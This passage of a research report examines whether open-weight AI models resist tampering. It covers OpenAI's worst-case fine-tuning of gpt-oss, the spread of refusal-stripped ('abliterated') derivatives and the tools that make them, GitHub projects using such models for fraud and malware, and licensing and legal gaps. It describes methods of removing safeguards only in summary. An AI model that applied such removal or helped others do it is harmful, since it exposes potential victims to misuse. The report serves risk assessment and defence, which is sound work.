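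A mutation that weakens escaped bacteria slows their spread, because they spread mainly by reproducing. A damaged derivative is no harder to copy than a good one, so the capability penalty can limit its spread only through people's choices about what to download. People can also share the method for removing refusals, as well as the resulting model. In November 2025, producers of stripped models began using a newly released tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. According to 10a Labs, they published about 89 original stripped models per month before the tool's release and about 338 per month afterwards.

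## Whether developers use these methods, and what published derivatives show

Developers of open-weight models have published almost nothing about training them to resist tampering. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards (the documents that accompany published models) of 16 model families. Ten were the most downloaded language models of 2025, limited to one per organisation, and six generated images or video. None of the documents mentions tamper-resistant training, a category in which the review includes self-destructing models.

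| Developer and model | Training to resist tampering | Tests after tampering | Selecting training data for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | No mention | Separate paper | One paragraph |
| Google, Gemma 3 | No mention | No mention | One to three sentences |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | No mention | No mention | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a method without reporting it. They chose the language models in October 2025, so the review doesn't cover releases from 2026. It also leaves out Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot.

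In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that Meta reported checking its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 contained a brief test of how often the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither company had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

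Developers mostly report ordinary safety training and some selection of training data. Six of the ten language-model reports mention data selection, though in some cases this means choosing examples for later safety training, not filtering pretraining text. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have also published separate models that screen requests and answers, but anyone who runs the main model on their own computer can leave the screening model out.

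Ordinary safety training can work well on a model as released. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families and ranked the two gpt-oss models among the three safest. OpenAI's own tests show that such a ranking is little evidence of how well a model's safeguards withstand tampering.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with reinforcement learning.

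OpenAI first removed the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. OpenAI therefore knew before release that the refusals could be removed without reducing the model's general ability.

The researchers then tried to increase the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

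For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. The trained model scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On external tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Some of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

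Cybersecurity training had less effect. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks a system's security to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Removing refusals did not help because the released model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

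Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Their comparison probably overstated the added risk, because they didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model.

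The case for release rested on the model's limited ability, so it would not apply to a model that became dangerous once someone removed its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. To keep releases safe, they suggest developing methods that prevent people from tuning a model towards certain tasks, citing TAR and the first self-destructing models as examples. They also warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk, but the total could still become dangerous.

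OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. They may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Halving the data is also a much weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half.

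### What derivatives keep and lose

A large share of open-model use involves derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of Hugging Face downloads go to models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model, 16% to models made by continued pretraining, and 4% to compressed versions. These figures probably include chat models that companies made from their own pretrained models, so they don't measure how much use goes to other people's modifications.

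Derivatives of models on Hugging Face tend to lose the original's restrictions and warnings. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared licences across 320,065 pairs of a model and its direct derivative. The licence changed in 15% of pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions and sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Derivatives' model cards were on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text.

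The same study found that two derivatives of one model resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. People evidently change models in similar ways. If they also fine-tune them in similar ways, a defence that withstands the few most common fine-tuning recipes could protect many derivatives from accidental damage. But the study compared the models' descriptions and labels, not their behaviour, so it can't show whether they still refused harmful requests.

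*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested behaviour and found that refusals varied less within model families than between them. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals on one test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. These are successive releases from one company, which can repeat its safety training each time, whereas someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually doesn't repeat that training.

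The behavioural evidence on third-party derivatives is thin. The eight Llama models that Han and Takahashi tested scored on average 9.5 points lower than the original chat model on general knowledge and reasoning, or 9.0 points without the pretrained model that they included. Safety and ability did not fall together in any regular way:

- A derivative edited to remove refusals lost 1.9 points on safety and 1.9 on general ability.
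- Another, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 and 12.5 points.
- Vikhr-Instruct, the only one that became safer, lost 5.4 points of general ability.

Average safety did not fall in a second group, made up of four models related to Qwen3-1.7B. The main change was that these models refused more harmless requests.

These models are all small, and Han and Takahashi chose them partly for their good documentation and deliberately included unsafe ones. Still, people published and shared these derivatives despite average losses about as large as the drop in MMLU that TAR caused. A user who wants a model for one job may not care about a lower general score, so a moderate capability penalty might deter fewer people than the simple adoption model implies.

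### Models advertised as uncensored

Some uploaders openly advertise that their derivatives' safeguards have been removed. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggest this. 10a Labs ran a similar search and separated original modifications from repackaged copies. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported the number of "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights directly to suppress refusals. There were about 600 such models in 2024.

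| Source and what it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, repositories with matching names or descriptions | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, original stripped models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, compressed copies of stripped models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
| NPR, abliterated models | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

The counts overlap, so adding them together would count some models more than once. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which may have brought in models that still had their safeguards. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its search results and excluded 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked the sorting by hand.

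Sokhansanj also tested whether such models behave as advertised. On average, twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. The groups were not matched pairs, and Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models when choosing the twenty, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, which rules out a general collapse of the kind SEAM aims for. This is expected, because none of the original developers is known to have used such a defence. Sokhansanj also concludes that these models give up no capability in exchange for compliance. The tests don't support this, because they measured only answers to unsafe requests, and a model can write fluent answers even if it has lost some of its reasoning or knowledge.

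A few accounts distribute most of the models. Five supplied 61% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, and three produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data. Removing a large account from Hugging Face would therefore affect many copies at once. The second-largest, Triangle104, with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that these models persist through other accounts and sites, but doesn't report how many it could still find.

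10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub projects that use or recommend stripped models. It classified 37% as general chatbots and 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were intended for hacking, fraud, writing malware or similar misuse. These percentages don't measure how much each type is used, because a project may have thousands of users or none.

### What download counts cannot show

The models in Sokhansanj's data had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single model with its safeguards in place, had 38.4 million. This suggests that models stripped of their safeguards are a small part of open-model use, but downloads are a poor measure of use.

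Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who rents a new cloud computer each day may download the same model each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. The figures also exclude downloads from other sites, which seem to matter a great deal. In the 10a Labs data, 43% of the projects mention Ollama, a tool with its own library of models, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

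Downloads also don't show what people do with a model. NPR notes that developers can't see the requests users make on their own computers. It describes a cybercrime forum user who told someone planning scam calls to try a tool that removes refusals. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These anecdotes can't establish how common either kind of use is.

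Searches for models advertised as having their safeguards removed also miss models that lost them by accident. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of Sokhansanj's five unmodified models, complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, more than twice the rate of any of the other four. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a Qwen model on text written by its larger R1 model. Its name would not suggest to a user that it was less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* likewise found that distillation may systematically weaken safety.

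### Who pays for tamper resistance

A developer that adopts one of these defences pays for the extra training and, on present evidence, often releases a less useful model. Most of the benefit goes to potential victims of misuse, who may never have heard of the model. Casper and colleagues describe private incentives to develop such safeguards as limited. They also consider the work risky and poorly rewarded for researchers, because enough tampering will defeat any safeguard.

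A model's popularity doesn't seem to depend on how much its developer says about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms in a model's documentation among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Counting terms is a crude measure, and users may care about safeguards without reading model cards, but the result gives developers no reason to expect more downloads if they publish more about safety.

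As in the adoption model, widely used rivals also limit what any one developer can achieve. Qwen models alone made up 19% of those 500. In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share of modified repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, while the share based on Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. If so, people switched to other models, but Sokhansanj didn't test this, and Phi may simply have become less popular.

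If developers can justify releasing a model by pointing to similar ones already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, each can cite the others and none has to make its safeguards durable. However, developers share one interest in better protection, since a serious incident involving any open model could lead to restrictions on all of them.

### Law, licences and recommendations

Legislation could change these incentives, but two of the main laws in force focus on disclosing risks, which does not make safeguards harder to remove. According to Chae and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations respectively.

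Smaller models fall well below both thresholds. A model with 8 billion weights would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the lower, European threshold, over ten times as many as Llama 3 used. Yet 10a Labs found that models with 3 to 8 billion weights accounted for 41% of the repositories it linked to safeguard removal, because they run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards.

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in a licence or a separate policy. Only 21% of the 500 models had such a policy, and 61% came with permissive licences of the kind used for open-source software. Chae and colleagues argue that the broad rights these licences grant leave little room for restrictions on use. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through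 a link. Even an enforceable policy would do little against anonymous users whom the developer can't observe.

Chae and colleagues therefore want licences written for open-weight models that include use restrictions, and a standard "safety card" that states which models a derivative came from and who shaped its behaviour. This would mostly help cooperative users who fine-tune a model and want to know whether it still refuses harmful requests.

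Casper and colleagues make more technical recommendations. They want researchers to train defences against a wider variety of attacks, to try tamper-resistance training for longer or during pretraining, and to study models that never learned a dangerous subject to learn what successful unlearning should look like. They also want developers to routinely test models after tampering when deciding whether to release them. No standard procedure for this exists yet, and they warn that weak tests would encourage superficial safeguards designed to pass them.

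Some of their proposals don't depend on the safeguard surviving. A developer could release a model in stages, first to a limited group or with part of the model kept on its own servers, and watch for misuse before publishing all the weights. Researchers could trace derivatives by marks hidden in the weights or by comparing the weights of different models. Current marks often disappear after fine-tuning, merging or compression, and methods for tracing ancestry can't yet handle millions of models.

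Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse, and they don't claim that these measures will be sufficient.
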